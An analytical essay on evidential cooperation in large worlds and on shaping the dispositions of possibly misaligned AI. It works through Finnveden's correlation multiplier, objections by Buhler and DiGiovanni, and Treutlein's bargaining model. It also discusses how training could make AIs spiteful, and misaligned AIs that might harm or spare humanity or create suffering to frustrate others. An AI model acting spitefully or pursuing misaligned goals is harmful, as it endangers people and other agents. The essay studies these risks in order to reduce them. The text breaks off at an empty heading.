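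It is uncertain whether an AI from Earth would ever meet aliens. *Cosmic AI safety* mentions several reasons to take the possibility seriously. Humans seem to have appeared early in the history of the universe, some models predict civilizations that expand until they run into one another, and silent civilizations might already control large regions. These reasons are theoretical, and nobody has observed an alien civilization. An AI could benefit distant agents without meeting them, but only if it reasons correctly about agents it has never seen.

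An AI that accepts ECL might also spare humanity. It would serve the values of distant agents in the hope that they were serving its own. If some of them wanted young civilizations to survive, it might leave humans a solar system instead of killing them. Finnveden notes that this requires agents whose universe-wide values favor preserving distant civilizations over other things the AI could do with the same resources. If the distant agents would rather have the AI use the Sun's energy to run a trillion happy digital minds, ECL gives it no reason to keep humans alive, even if a solar system is only a small share of the AI's resources.

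Someone who cares only about her own family has no reason to practice ECL herself, but she may have a reason to want a misaligned AI to practice it. If the AI accepted the argument for ECL and the distant agents wanted humans to survive, the AI would protect her family even if she rejected EDT.

Finally, distant misaligned AIs might share the misaligned AI's values. Suppose that many AIs elsewhere want staples. If humans fail at alignment but their AI makes staples competently, those distant AIs get more of what they want. Humans who arranged this would be hoping that their choice was evidence that distant AIs would also serve human values. This is the weakest of the three bases for acting now, because it requires human choices to be evidence about the choices of AIs, which have different minds and face different decisions. Finnveden also finds it very hard to tell which changes to an AI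 would be good for distant AIs and which would be bad.

### Finnveden's model

Finnveden tried to estimate how much more people should care about benefits to distant civilizations once they accept ECL. In his model, people on Earth can use the same effort either to benefit their own universe-wide values by *x* units or to benefit the values of a civilization picked at random from *N* distant ones by 1 unit. The random pick represents work that helps many civilizations with different values, such as making AI less prone to needless conflict.

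For each civilization *i*, the overlap *v(i)* measures how much we care about a benefit to its values compared with the same benefit to our own. An overlap of 1 means that we care equally, and an overlap of 0 means that we do not care at all. Our acausal influence *c(i)* is the probability that civilization *i*'s choice goes along with ours; otherwise, its choice is independent of ours. The average overlap is

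*f = Σ v(i) / N*

where Σ means adding up over all *N* civilizations.

Without ECL, a unit of benefit to a random civilization is worth *f* to us, because on average we share that much of its values. We should therefore benefit our own values when *x* is greater than *f*.

With ECL, we also have to count what our choice tells us about the others. If we benefit our own values, each civilization *i* becomes more likely, by *c(i)*, to benefit its own values by *x* units. We value that at *x* × *v(i)*. If we help a random civilization, each civilization *i* becomes more likely, by *c(i)*, to help a random civilization too, and we value that at *f*. The two options are then worth

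*own values: x × Σ c(i)v(i)*

*random civilization: f × Σ c(i)*

What we do ourselves is one term among a vast number and hardly affects either sum. We should now benefit our own values only if

*x > f × Σ c(i) / Σ c(i)v(i)*

The right-hand side is the weight that a benefit to a random civilization should get with ECL. Dividing it by *f*, the weight without ECL, gives the factor by which ECL raises the importance of helping distant civilizations:

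*multiplier = Σ c(i) / Σ c(i)v(i)*

We can split our influence on each civilization into a part that goes with shared values, *c(i)v(i)*, and a part that goes with values we do not share, *c(i)(1 − v(i))*. The multiplier is therefore also

*multiplier = 1 + Σ c(i)(1 − v(i)) / Σ c(i)v(i)*

Finnveden then uses two averages. Our influence weighted by overlap is *a* = Σ *c(i)v(i)* / Σ *v(i)*, and our influence weighted by lack of overlap is *b* = Σ *c(i)(1 − v(i))* / Σ (1 − *v(i)*). If each civilization either shares our values completely or not at all, *a* is simply our average influence on those that share them and *b* our average influence on the rest. The overlaps add up to *Nf* and the lacks of overlap to *N*(1 − *f*), so the multiplier becomes

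*multiplier = 1 + (b/a) × (1 − f)/f*

and the weight, which is *f* times the multiplier, becomes

*weight = f + (1 − f) × (b/a)*

If our choices are as much evidence about agents who do not share our values as about agents who do, *b* equals *a* and the weight is *f* + (1 − *f*) = 1. We should then count a stranger's values as much as our own, as Oesterheld concluded by assuming that everyone makes the same choice. If our choices are evidence only about agents who share our values, *b* is 0 and the weight stays at *f*, so ECL makes no difference. Most of the disagreement about ECL is over how large *b* is relative to *a*.

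### What the numbers give

Finnveden estimates *f* by considering two possibilities for what he would value after careful thought. He gives a one-third probability to fairly simple values, such as pleasure, and guesses that a third of evolved civilizations with universe-wide values would share them. He gives a two-thirds probability to complex values that depend on the details of human history, in which case he would value a benefit to a distant evolved civilization at 10% of a benefit to his own values. The weighted average is ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅔ × 0.10 = 0.178, or about 18%.

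Finnveden says he feels "pretty clueless" about *b/a*. He supposes that our choices are on average a third as much evidence about agents with other values as about agents who share ours. The multiplier is then

*1 + ⅓ × 0.822/0.178 ≈ 2.5*

and the weight rises from 0.18 to about 0.45. Suppose that a research group could provide 30 units to its own values or 100 units to random distant civilizations. Without ECL, the 100 units are worth 18 to the group, so it should choose the 30. With ECL they are worth 45, so it should help the distant civilizations.

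Finnveden warns against taking the figures seriously. His range of 1.5 to 10 is his guess at what he would conclude after much more thought. With *f* at 18%, the multiplier cannot exceed 1/0.178 = 5.6 unless our choices are stronger evidence about people who disagree with us than about people who agree. Reaching 10 with *b/a* at one third would require an average overlap with aliens of about 4%, much less than he assumes in his example.

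It is also unclear how to combine the two possibilities for one's values. Finnveden's *f* would be 33% and his multiplier 1.7 if he were sure of simple values, or 10% and 4 if he were sure of complex ones. Averaging the weights from the two cases gives the same 0.45 as before. But averaging makes sense only if he can trade off two moral outlooks as if they were two bets, which he admits is debatable.

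How much the multiplier adds depends on how valuable shaping is without it. In the running example of the first section, a multiplier of 2.5 would raise the value of shaping from 0.05 to at most 0.125 points, still an eighth of the value of cutting the probability of misalignment by one percentage point. If the disposition improved the outcome by only 0.05 points instead of 5, the value of shaping would be negligible with or without ECL. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* argues that how an uncontrolled AI treats alien life might matter a lot, but its tentative best guess is that influencing futures in which humans have lost control is less important than keeping control.

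### Why ECL matters most to people who otherwise care little about aliens

In the formula for the weight, ECL adds (1 − *f*) × *b/a* to a person's existing concern for aliens. The addition is largest for someone who starts with almost none. The table below shows the weight that a benefit to a random civilization should get at different starting levels of concern, with the multiplier in brackets.

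| Average overlap *f* (weight without ECL) | Weight with ECL if *b/a* = 1/10 | Weight with ECL if *b/a* = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 (×11) | 0.34 (×34) |
| 0.05 | 0.15 (×2.9) | 0.37 (×7.3) |
| 0.18 | 0.26 (×1.5) | 0.45 (×2.5) |
| 0.50 | 0.55 (×1.1) | 0.67 (×1.3) |

Accepting ECL would change little for a person who already gives aliens' values half the weight of her own, since working for them would become only 1.1 to 1.3 times as important to her. Someone who gives them 1% should care about them 11 to 34 times as much as before. Without ECL, the first person gives aliens' values 50 times as much weight as the second does, but the gap shrinks to a factor of about two if both accept ECL and set *b/a* at one third.

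Nguyen and Aldred give an example with a million agents, of whom 10,000 share the player's values and 990,000 do not. Each agent can take $1 for her own values or produce $3 to be split evenly among all the agents' values. The player's choice adds 0.002 to the probability that an agent who shares her values will choose the same option, and 0.001 to the probability that an agent with other values will. If she takes the $1, she can expect about $21 to go to her values, nearly all of it from agents who share them. If she produces the $3, she can expect about $30 to go to her values, of which $29.70 comes from agents who don't share them.

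Finnveden's formula leads to the same choice. The average overlap is 0.01 and *b/a* is ½, so the weight is 0.01 + 0.99 × ½ ≈ 0.5. Taking $1 instead of producing $3 gives the player a third of a dollar for each dollar she could have produced for everyone, which is less than the weight.

If both influences are halved, the player gets about $11 from taking the dollar and $15 from cooperating, so she should still cooperate. The absolute strength of acausal influence hardly matters once the population is large. But if only her influence on agents with other values is halved, she gets about $15.50 from cooperating and still gets $21 from taking the dollar. Nguyen and Aldred therefore treat the ratio of the two influences as decisive and describe its size as highly contested.

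### Why adding distant misaligned AIs changes little

So far, the estimate has left out distant civilizations that misaligned AIs control. Finnveden assumed at first that our choices are no evidence about what those AIs choose, so *c(i)* is 0 for these civilizations. They therefore add nothing to either sum in the multiplier, and neither do civilizations that care only about what happens near them. But leaving them out does affect the weight. If half of the civilizations that an AI from Earth might help shared none of our values and were beyond our influence, the average overlap across all the civilizations it might help would be 9%. The multiplier would still be 2.5, but the weight would fall from 0.45 to 0.23.

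Finnveden then considers the possibility that our choices are also evidence about distant misaligned AIs. He concludes that including these AIs would at most double the multiplier. He does not expect civilizations under them to be much more numerous than civilizations whose values come from evolved species, so including them adds a group of about the same size, on which we have less influence. He also thinks the case for cooperating with them is weaker.

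We can check this with a hundred evolved civilizations. Finnveden's inputs are an average overlap of 18% and an influence of 3 percentage points where values are shared and 1 point where they are not, which give a multiplier of 2.5. Adding a hundred civilizations run by AIs that share none of our values raises the multiplier to 2.9 if our influence on each is 0.2 percentage points, and to 5.1 if it is as strong as our average influence on the evolved civilizations. The multiplier would be much higher only if there were many more misaligned AIs than evolved civilizations, or if our influence on the AIs were unexpectedly strong.

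There may also be agents that are neither evolved species nor AIs built by such species. They don't affect the calculation as long as neither side tries to help or harm the other. But Finnveden accepts that if most of the benefit of improving a misaligned AI went to such agents, his model would miss most of what matters.

### Whether other civilizations face the same choice

The derivation assumes that when we choose between *x* units for ourselves and 1 unit for a random civilization, the agents we influence are choosing between the same amounts. Finnveden considers this a bit shaky but good enough for a first estimate. Other civilizations might face the same decision as us, if they too are about to build powerful AI and must divide their effort between aligning it and making it cooperative. Or they might face a different decision, such as how to use a galaxy they already own, but still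 weigh their own values against everyone's in the same way.

The result changes if our opportunities to help are unusual. Suppose other civilizations give up as much as we do when they help a stranger but provide only half as much. Our choice to help is then evidence of benefits half as large, and with Finnveden's numbers the weight falls from 0.45 to 0.23. The research group choosing between 30 units for itself and 100 for others should then help itself instead. If the others' sacrifices were also half as large, both sums would shrink equally and the weight would stay at 0.45. The model therefore requires the ratio between what civilizations give up and what they provide to be similar, but the absolute amounts can differ.

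Shaping AI may well be an unusual opportunity. A civilization builds its first very powerful AI only once, and before that it can do very little for distant agents. Finnveden is somewhat reassured that civilizations with no analogous choice drop out of the formula. This reassurance holds if the same proportion drops out among civilizations that share our values as among those that don't. If the civilizations that face a choice like ours mostly share our values, *b/a* falls, and so does the multiplier.

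Nguyen and Aldred try to show that one agent's choice can be evidence about another's even when their actions differ. In their example, three agents form a ring, and each can give money to the next but cannot receive any from her. The agents know that they reason almost identically, but their actions look different. One gives money by clapping her hands, for example. She can still think of her decision as whether to keep money or give it, and expect the others to do the same. Her decision to give is then evidence that the agent who can help her will also give. Nguyen and Aldred suggest that people on Earth likewise face one very general decision, whether to commit to acting cooperatively toward other agents who practice ECL.

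A more general description brings in more agents, which raises the sum of the *c(i)*, but it also makes the outcome less predictable and lowers the benefit from each agent. In the ring, giving money means the same thing for everyone, whereas a distant civilization that has committed to being cooperative in general might misjudge what others want or have nothing useful to offer. Nguyen and Aldred expect agents to be fairly competent at helping one another, partly because they think much better guesses about distant values will be possible in the future.

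In a model from *Comparing alignment to other AGI interventions*, a civilization first tries to align its AI, and work on making a misaligned AI cooperative has an effect only if alignment fails. Suppose that 10% of civilizations share our values, that each civilization has a 20% chance of failing at alignment, and that the work always succeeds. Suppose also that our decision to do this work makes civilizations with our values 3 percentage points more likely to do it and the others 1 point more likely. Civilizations with our values then add 0.10 × 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.0006 to the expected share of AIs that are cooperative but have values different from ours. Civilizations with other values add 0.90 × 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.0016, where the last factor excludes misaligned AIs that happen to end up with our values. Almost three quarters of the effect comes from civilizations that do not share our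 values, even though our influence on each of them is a third as strong.

The same model includes a tradeoff between types of work. Effort that a civilization puts into making misaligned AI cooperative cannot go into alignment, so our choice to do such work is also evidence that others do less alignment work. The model divides effort among three types of intervention, and each unit of evidence that others choose one type counts as half a unit of evidence against each of the other two. Finnveden's comparison already includes this tradeoff in a simpler form, because everyone in it chooses between two options.

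The model assumes that alignment is about equally hard for all civilizations and the work about equally effective everywhere. Small evidential effects did not dominate the other considerations, but under many assumptions they changed which intervention ranked best. *Comparing alignment to other AGI interventions* expresses reservations about relying on these effects, because a decision on Earth may depend so much on accidents of human history that it provides hardly any evidence about what happens elsewhere.

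## Whether our decisions correlate with those of agents who have other values

Finnveden's ratio *b/a* measures how strongly our choices are evidence about what agents with other values do, relative to agents who share our values. How much ECL should change what a person does depends heavily on this ratio, which he guessed is one third.

### The case that values make no difference

The argument for ECL does not depend on a person's values. Someone who wants less suffering and someone who wants more art would go through the same steps about a large universe and the agents in it who reason alike. Finnveden takes this as a reason to think that a person's decision to act on the argument is equally strong evidence about the decisions of everyone who considers it, whatever their values, which would make the ratio 1.

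Oesterheld supports this view by arguing that rationality is independent of values, so an agent can reason well in pursuit of almost any goal. It is therefore plausible that agents with other values sometimes reason as we do. But they might still be much rarer among the agents who decide as we do than in the universe as a whole, in which case *b/a* would be low.

A little evidence for such correlation comes from Earth, where, as Finnveden points out, upside-focused and downside-focused people have thought about ECL in similar ways. But these people belong to one species and share much of their culture, so the similarity is weaker evidence about agents who share neither with them.

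### The case that agents like us share our values

Finnveden also gives a counterargument. A person learns most of what she knows about how others respond to arguments like ECL by watching what they do. Her own decision may therefore add information mainly about agents who are especially similar to her, and shared values may be part of that similarity. Her choice is the strongest evidence about her exact duplicates, but Finnveden is concerned with a far larger class of agents. The evidence about them is weaker but matters more in total, so the counterargument depends on whether they tend to share her values.

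Whether a person's decision correlates with those of agents who have other values depends on what she is unsure of before she decides. Suppose Anna will drop her project to help a stranger's cause only if she finds the argument for ECL convincing and can bear to give the project up. Suppose also that everyone reacts to the argument as she does, but only agents with her values share her attachment to the project. Other agents have their own attachments, which are independent of hers but equally likely to stop them.

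Suppose Anna is 90% sure that the argument will convince her and 50% sure that she can bear to drop the project. Then a stranger with other values helps with probability 50% if Anna helps and 41% if she does not. For agents with her values, the probabilities are 100% and 0%, so *b/a* is 0.09. If she is instead 50% sure that the argument will convince her and 90% sure that she can bear to drop the project, the stranger's probabilities become 90% and 8%, and *b/a* is 0.82. Two people who accept EDT can therefore disagree widely about the ratio.

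Buhler argues in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* that the ratio is probably low or impossible to estimate. He accepts that ECL is rational in theory but denies that it should change which problems people work on. He wrote the essay in June 2023 and published it later with a warning that it may not reflect his current views.

According to Buhler, two agents' decisions are connected only if they have compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. He thinks ECL's supporters tend to assume that a shared decision theory is enough. Agents who meet all three conditions most likely have a common origin, such as similar genes or experiences, just as two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related. That origin also shapes their values. Suppose Alice plays two prisoner's dilemmas after lunch, one against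 her pre-lunch self and one against a random ECL supporter from another part of the universe. Buhler expects readers to bet confidently that her decision is connected with her earlier self's.

He treats any two agents as either connected or not. On that assumption, Finnveden's multiplier is 1 plus the ratio of connected agents with other values to connected agents who share ours. If ten connected agents share our values for every one who does not, the multiplier is 1.1. Finnveden's guesses imply about three connected agents with other values for every two who share ours. Buhler doubts that anyone can estimate this ratio reliably.

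Buhler also believes that such connections are fragile. Alice's mood, or who explains ECL to her, could change her conclusion, so even two versions of her on different days may not be connected. This point alone does not lower the multiplier, because it also weakens her connection with agents who share her values. His case depends on the argument from common origin, which is convincing when it compares Alice's earlier self with a stranger. It is weaker if most agents who share her values are strangers too, since an alien utilitarian may have arrived at Alice's values through a very different history.

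DiGiovanni reaches a similar conclusion in his 2025 objection, and Buhler thinks an earlier piece by DiGiovanni states Buhler's case better than he did himself. DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making in which agents' decisions plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. In that model, Finnveden's *b* is small compared with *a*. DiGiovanni applies his doubt to humans and early AIs, and thinks it probably holds for advanced superintelligences too.

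If it does hold for superintelligences, it also undermines the previous section's hope that a misaligned AI that accepts ECL might spare humanity because some distant agents want young civilizations to survive. If an AI's choices are evidence only about what AIs with the same goals choose, it could accept ECL completely and still gain nothing by serving agents with other goals.

### Replies to the objection

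*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of replies to common objections, accepts that agents face very different options and mentions unpublished work that argues this makes ECL irrelevant. Its best guess is that the differences reduce the value of ECL without eliminating it, because agents with different options could all still make the general commitment to cooperate that Nguyen and Aldred describe.

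A critic can answer that a person may be unable to make such a commitment. When that person later has a chance to do something good for others but bad by her own values, she has to decide again, and her decision is evidence mainly about agents in the same concrete situation. She could try to change herself by cruder means, such as spending time among people with different values, but the more specific the method, the fewer distant agents face a similar choice. The people who decide how to train an AI face this problem, though an AI that could reliably bind itself might avoid it.

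Buhler also argues that we may not know whom to help. Even if some agents whose decisions correlate with ours have other values, those values may be unrepresentative of the values in the universe, and nobody on Earth knows what they are. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* proposes making AI broadly cooperative, which largely avoids this difficulty, but cooperation is still worthwhile only if enough of the agents we influence have other values.

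### Finnveden's 10% estimate and what depends on it

Finnveden suspects that his actions are somewhat weaker evidence about people who do not share his values, but "not a huge amount less". Averaging over his uncertainty, he concludes that they are at least 10% as much evidence about those people as about people who share his values, so he should care at least 10% as much about their values as about his own. He made this estimate when discussing upside-focused and downside-focused people. For distant civilizations he guesses one third, which is still above 10%, although one would expect a lower ratio for aliens because they differ more from us.

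Someone can arrive at an average of 10% while thinking that *b/a* is probably 0. If she gives a 90% chance to its being 0 and a 10% chance to its being 1, the average is 10%, provided that her influence on agents who share her values is the same in both cases. To dismiss ECL, she would have to be nearly certain that DiGiovanni is right.

In 2018, Treutlein proposed a different argument from uncertainty, a wager in favor of acting as if one's decisions correlate with those of agents who are not exact copies of oneself. A reader commenting on Finnveden's estimate objected that these agents may still share one's values. In that case, accepting the wager would not change what one does.

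The table below shows how Finnveden's result depends on *b/a* if *f*, the average overlap with other civilizations' values, stays at his estimate of about 0.18. The last column applies the multiplier to the running example, assuming that shaping does good only by benefiting distant civilizations.

| *b/a* | Multiplier | Weight of a benefit to a random civilization | Value of shaping in the example |
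|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 1.00 | 0.28 points |
| 1/3 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.13 points |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.07 points |
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.19 | 0.05 points |
| 0 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.05 points |

Even the highest value in the table for shaping is less than a third of the 1 point gained by cutting the probability of misalignment by one percentage point. The dispute over correlation would therefore not change which kind of work comes first in this example for someone who already cares this much about aliens. It could still change the decision in closer cases, such as that of the research group that could provide 30 units to its own values or 100 to random civilizations. That group should help the civilizations if *b/a* is above about 0.15. Finnveden's guess of one third is above that threshold, but his minimum of 10% is below it.

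For someone whose *f* is 0.01, the multiplier is 100 if *b/a* is 1 and 2 if *b/a* is 0.01. The strength of her reason to help distant civilizations therefore depends mostly on *b/a*, which nobody knows how to measure.

### Correlation with misaligned AIs

Distant misaligned AIs probably differ from us more than aliens do, both in their minds and in the decisions they face. Finnveden would therefore be surprised if ECL implied that we should give a random AI's values more than half the weight of our own.

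Cooperation with such AIs also requires them to have a reason to cooperate with us. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden works out when two groups with different goals can both expect to gain. In one example, Alice wants paperclips and lives in a world where a paperclip costs $6 and a staple costs $1. Bob wants staples and lives in a world where both cost $6. Alice can therefore make six staples for each paperclip she gives up, while Bob can make only one paperclip for each staple he gives up.

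Suppose first that there is only one agent of each kind, and that following a deal makes the other agent 10 percentage points more likely to follow it. Each side's influence is multiplied by what it can provide to the other for each unit it gives up, and the product for both sides is 0.1 × 6 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.06. A deal can be worthwhile for both only if this product is above 1.

Now suppose there are vast numbers of agents like Alice and like Bob. Each has an influence of 10 points on agents with the other goal and 20 points on agents with her own goal. If Alice follows the deal, her main cost is that many other paperclip makers also become more likely to give up paperclips. The deal is good for her if the paperclips she can expect from Bob's group outnumber those she can expect her own group to give up, and the corresponding condition holds for Bob. Combining the two conditions gives

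*r × s × G × H > 1*

where *r* and *s* are each side's influence on the other group divided by its influence on its own, and *G* and *H* are what each side can provide for every unit it gives up. The numbers of agents in the two groups cancel out, because a deal can ask more of one side than of the other. In the example the product is ½ × ½ × 6 × 1 = 1.5, so a deal is possible.

A low correlation between humans and misaligned AIs enters the formula twice, once for each side. If each side's influence on the other is a tenth of its influence on its own kind, *G* × *H* has to exceed 100. The two sides could meet this condition by each providing more than ten units for every unit they give up. If each side's influence on the other were a third of its influence on its own kind, more than three units each would be enough.

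Finnveden describes a case in which someone might have more influence on AIs than on other evolved beings. She follows EDT and believes that many AIs do too, but that almost nobody does before AGI arrives. Her *r* could then be above 1. But the AIs would see little chance of influencing beings who mostly reject EDT, so their *s* would be low, and Finnveden expects *r* × *s* to stay below 1. If *r* were 2 and *s* were 0.1, for example, *G* × *H* would have to exceed 5. Finnveden's calculation also assumes that each group's members are in the same situation and that everyone knows the relevant numbers, whereas humans would be guessing what distant AIs believe about them.

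### Treutlein's bargaining model

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) presents a formal model of agents who are uncertain about one another's values and circumstances. Each agent knows what she wants and what she can do, and has beliefs about how common other kinds of agents are. The agents must settle on one of many possible compromises without communicating.

Treutlein argues that the agents might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, the compromise with the largest product of gains over what each would get without cooperating. If one compromise gives two agents gains of 8 and 2 and another gives them 5 and 4, the solution is the second, because its product is 20 and the first's is 16. Treutlein uses a version that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten devised for bargaining with private information.

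Treutlein uses an idea from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn to explain why anyone would keep to this compromise. In an ordinary equilibrium, each agent's action is best if she holds the others' actions fixed, so in a prisoner's dilemma both players defect. In a dependency equilibrium, each agent's action is best given what she can infer from it about the others' actions. If Anna is certain that her near-copy will match her choice, she expects $3 from cooperating and $1 from defecting, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein generalizes a theorem of Spohn's to show that the Nash bargaining solution is also a dependency equilibrium.

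This result shows that agents with different values could keep to a fair compromise if they had suitable beliefs about one another, but not that they should have those beliefs. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, in which the players believe that they choose independently. DiGiovanni could accept the theorem and still deny that real agents are correlated enough for it to apply.

Treutlein can also use the model to study how the gains from cooperation shrink as agents become less confident that potential partners exist. In a simple example, each of two agents can give up 1 unit to give the other 3, and if both exist, they are certain to make the same choice. An agent who thinks the other exists with probability *p* expects to gain 3*p* − 1 units by cooperating. That is 2 units if she is certain the other exists, half a unit if *p* is 50%, and nothing if *p* is one third.

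Treutlein also notes that some cooperators may do better by excluding others. In Finnveden's example, two players each have a button that takes $1 from the player who presses it and $1 from Kim, and gives the other player $3. If both press, each gains $2 and Kim loses $2. Kim has a button that takes $1 from her and gives $1 to each of the two players, and all three can transfer money. If all three press, their combined gain is $3, so giving the two players the $2 each that they could get without Kim's cooperation would leave her worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Each of the two can reason that if she cooperates with the other and ignores Kim, the other will probably do the same. A high correlation among all three therefore does not ensure a deal that benefits them all.

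### Gloor's asymmetries and superrationalizing

In CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Gloor lists how agents who might cooperate through ECL differ. Some values are more common than others, or easier to benefit. Some agents know more about other agents' values, and simple values such as utilitarianism are probably better known than values peculiar to one culture. Agents also differ in their expertise, how advanced their civilization is, how much they have already invested in their current priorities, and how much risk they accept. People with minority values may be drawn to whatever the larger community admires.

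Gloor also mentions that people whose priorities are partly opposed to others' may think about cooperation more often, discover ECL earlier and take it more seriously. If so, the values of agents who act on ECL are not a random sample, and these agents' decisions could be correlated partly because of what they value, as Buhler and DiGiovanni suspect.

Gloor thinks these asymmetries complicate ECL but don't make it unworkable. Agents can use the same general method for choosing whom to help even if it leads them to do different things. One agent might work on a priority that her values share with several others, while another uses a rare skill to help a value system that is usually hard to benefit. Since nobody can calculate the ideal compromise, Gloor recommends simple rules he calls cooperation heuristics. If everyone follows them carefully, these rules should benefit each value system in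 proportion to how common and powerful its supporters are. He considers it legitimate to doubt that humans can follow such rules well enough to gain anything.

His main worry is what he calls superrationalizing, in which a person thinks she is following one rule but actually chooses by another. He imagines Straightforwardists, whose priorities most value systems share, and Complicatedists, whose priorities few others share. The Straightforwardists decide that a crude rule is good enough and support whatever is obviously popular, which favors their own priorities. The Complicatedists fear that others will overlook them, so they take special care of values even rarer than theirs. Each group expects the others to follow its rule, but it chose that rule because of its own position, which the others do not share.

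Someone choosing between the two reasons for shaping AI could make the same mistake. Suppose a downside-focused researcher can spend a year preventing conflict between AIs, which is worth 10 units to her values and 4 to upside-focused values. She also has rare skills in alignment, and a year of that work is worth 6 units to her values and 12 to upside-focused values. For a distant upside-focused researcher, a year of alignment work is worth 10 units to his values and 4 to hers, while a year of preventing conflict is worth 6 to his and 12 to hers. If both choose the work with the larger total benefit, each side gets 6 + 12 = 18 units, compared with 10 + 4 = 14 if both choose the work that is best by their own values.

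The first researcher might tell herself that she follows a cooperative rule, observe that almost all agents dislike suffering, and go on preventing conflict. If she chose that work because she already preferred it, her choice is evidence that the other researcher will also find a cooperative reason to do what he already preferred. She then expects 18 units when she should expect 14. She may also believe that she has two independent reasons for her project, when both come from her concern about suffering.

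Uncertainty about *b/a* makes this mistake easier to make. She can assume a ratio of one third when cooperation suits her and 0.1 when it would require her to give up a favorite project, and find support for either figure in Finnveden's work. To guard against this, she could choose a ratio before working out which project it favors.

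## AI dispositions that both reasons favour

Some dispositions would be worth giving an AI whether or not ECL is right, so developers could work on them without first settling how strongly our choices correlate with those of distant agents. How an AI deals with other powerful agents matters for preventing suffering because such encounters could end in war or in a threat being carried out. It also matters to someone who accepts ECL, because she gives some weight to what the other side wants even if she does not share its values.

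### Absence of spite and of refusal to compromise

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if it wants, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. It may be spiteful towards everyone, towards a particular group, or only towards agents it thinks have done wrong, in which case it is vengeful. An AI that levels a town to build a factory frustrates the residents' preferences, but it is not spiteful if an empty site would have suited it just as well. An AI that punishes theft only to deter more theft is not spiteful either.

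Spite can remove agreements that two agents would otherwise accept. Red and Blue, the equally strong AIs from the earlier example, dispute a hundred galaxies, and a war would leave each with 40 on average. Without spite, both prefer any division that gives each side more than 40. Now suppose that each AI also loses *s* points for every galaxy the other gets. If *s* is 0.5, war is worth 40 − 0.5 × 40 = 20 points to each. A division of 45 to 55 is worth only 45 − 0.5 × 55 = 17.5 points to the side with 45, so that side would rather fight. The smallest share that either AI will accept is

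*(40 + 60s) / (1 + s)*

and the range of possible agreements shrinks as *s* grows.

| Spite *s* of both AIs | Value of war to each | Smallest share each accepts | Divisions both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | anything from 40–60 to 60–40 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 46.7 | 46.7–53.3 to 53.3–46.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | only 50–50 |
| 1.5 | −20 | 52 | none |

If only Red is spiteful, there is always some division in this example that both sides would accept. Blue gets 40 galaxies on average from war, so it would accept 40 in a settlement. Red would then get 60, which is 20 more than it gets on average from war, and Blue would be as badly off as if they had fought. But if *s* is 0.5 and Blue doesn't know that Red is spiteful, Blue might offer Red 45 galaxies as its final offer, which Red would reject. If Blue does know, it has to offer Red at least 46.7, so Red gets better terms by being spiteful.

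An AI can also refuse to compromise without wishing anyone harm. Suppose Red believes it is owed 65 galaxies and will go to war rather than accept less. Blue will not settle for 35, so they fight, and Red gets 40 galaxies on average when it could have had 50 or more by compromising. Macé and colleagues mention an excessive concern for honor or status as another preference that could make conflict more likely. Such a concern might produce this kind of stubbornness.

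### How training could produce spite

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. An AI that wants to win and an AI that wants its opponent to lose therefore make the same moves and earn the same reward. If developers train an AI only on such games, its rewards do not favor the harmless motive over the spiteful one. The two motives lead to different behavior only when the AI later enters a situation where both sides could gain.

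Developers could create a similar pressure by ranking AIs against one another. Suppose an AI can either earn 3 points for itself, or earn 1 point and take 4 from its rival. The first option gives it the higher score, but the second improves its position relative to the rival by 5 points instead of 3. If developers keep whichever AI finishes ahead, they therefore select for harming the rival. They would select for the harmless option if they judged each AI by its own score instead.

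Macé and colleagues describe other ways an AI could become spiteful that do not require zero-sum games. Spite can make threats believable. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses, so a driver known not to mind a crash can make others swerve. An AI might also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate even when they gain nothing from it. Or it might learn to cooperate in a group where everyone expects any cheater to be punished forever. Since nobody cheats, no AI carries out the punishment during training, so training does not select against excessive punishment.

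The evidence for these routes comes mainly from theory and from analogies with humans. Few people wish to harm others unconditionally, but the wish to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere. According to a review that Macé and colleagues cite, people do not seem to think consciously about deterrence when they take revenge, and they sometimes do so in ways that would deter no one. If AIs pick up spite from human examples, vengefulness may therefore be its most likely form.

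Developers could respond by judging AIs on absolute scores, removing vengeful examples from training data, and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. Some zero-sum training may be worth keeping, such as debate, a proposed method for supervising advanced AI in which two AIs argue against each other before a judge. The method depends on this competition.

Both reasons favour removing spite. A spiteful AI may create suffering because it values the result, and it minds war less because it likes to see the other side lose. As the earlier galaxy example showed, even weak spite can make an AI better off carrying out a threat than dropping it. Macé and colleagues add that spite could keep aligned AIs from forming an alliance strong enough to deter misaligned ones. They think conflict between AIs greatly lowers the value of the future only if at least one AI cares somewhat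 about what humans want, since otherwise the AIs would ignore human preferences with or without a war.

For someone who accepts ECL, removing spite from AI is one way to benefit a distant civilization without knowing what it values. A spiteful AI could harm even a civilization it never meets. If it inferred that distant agents care about suffering wherever it occurs, it could frustrate them by creating suffering in its own galaxies. Both reasons favour preventing this suffering, since it is bad in itself and by the distant agents' standards.

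Removing spite could backfire by weakening an AI's bargaining position. With *s* at 0.5, Red could count on at least 46.7 galaxies from a well-informed opponent, but without spite it might have to accept 41. If Red is aligned with humans, they share this loss. Macé and colleagues expect the effect to be small, because other AIs may not be able to observe how spiteful Red is or may have already decided how to treat it. The loss also matters less to humans if Red is misaligned, and they would be shaping Red in case it is. Macé and colleagues conclude that reducing spite is "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

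It is harder to say how willing an AI should be to compromise. An AI that never punishes anyone cannot deter attacks, and one that gives in to everyone invites threats. Even an AI disposed to accept reasonable bargains could make threats more attractive if it treats extortion as a bargain. Developers would have to teach it to tell trades from threats, and would need tests that distinguish spite from justified punishment.

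### Surrogate goals

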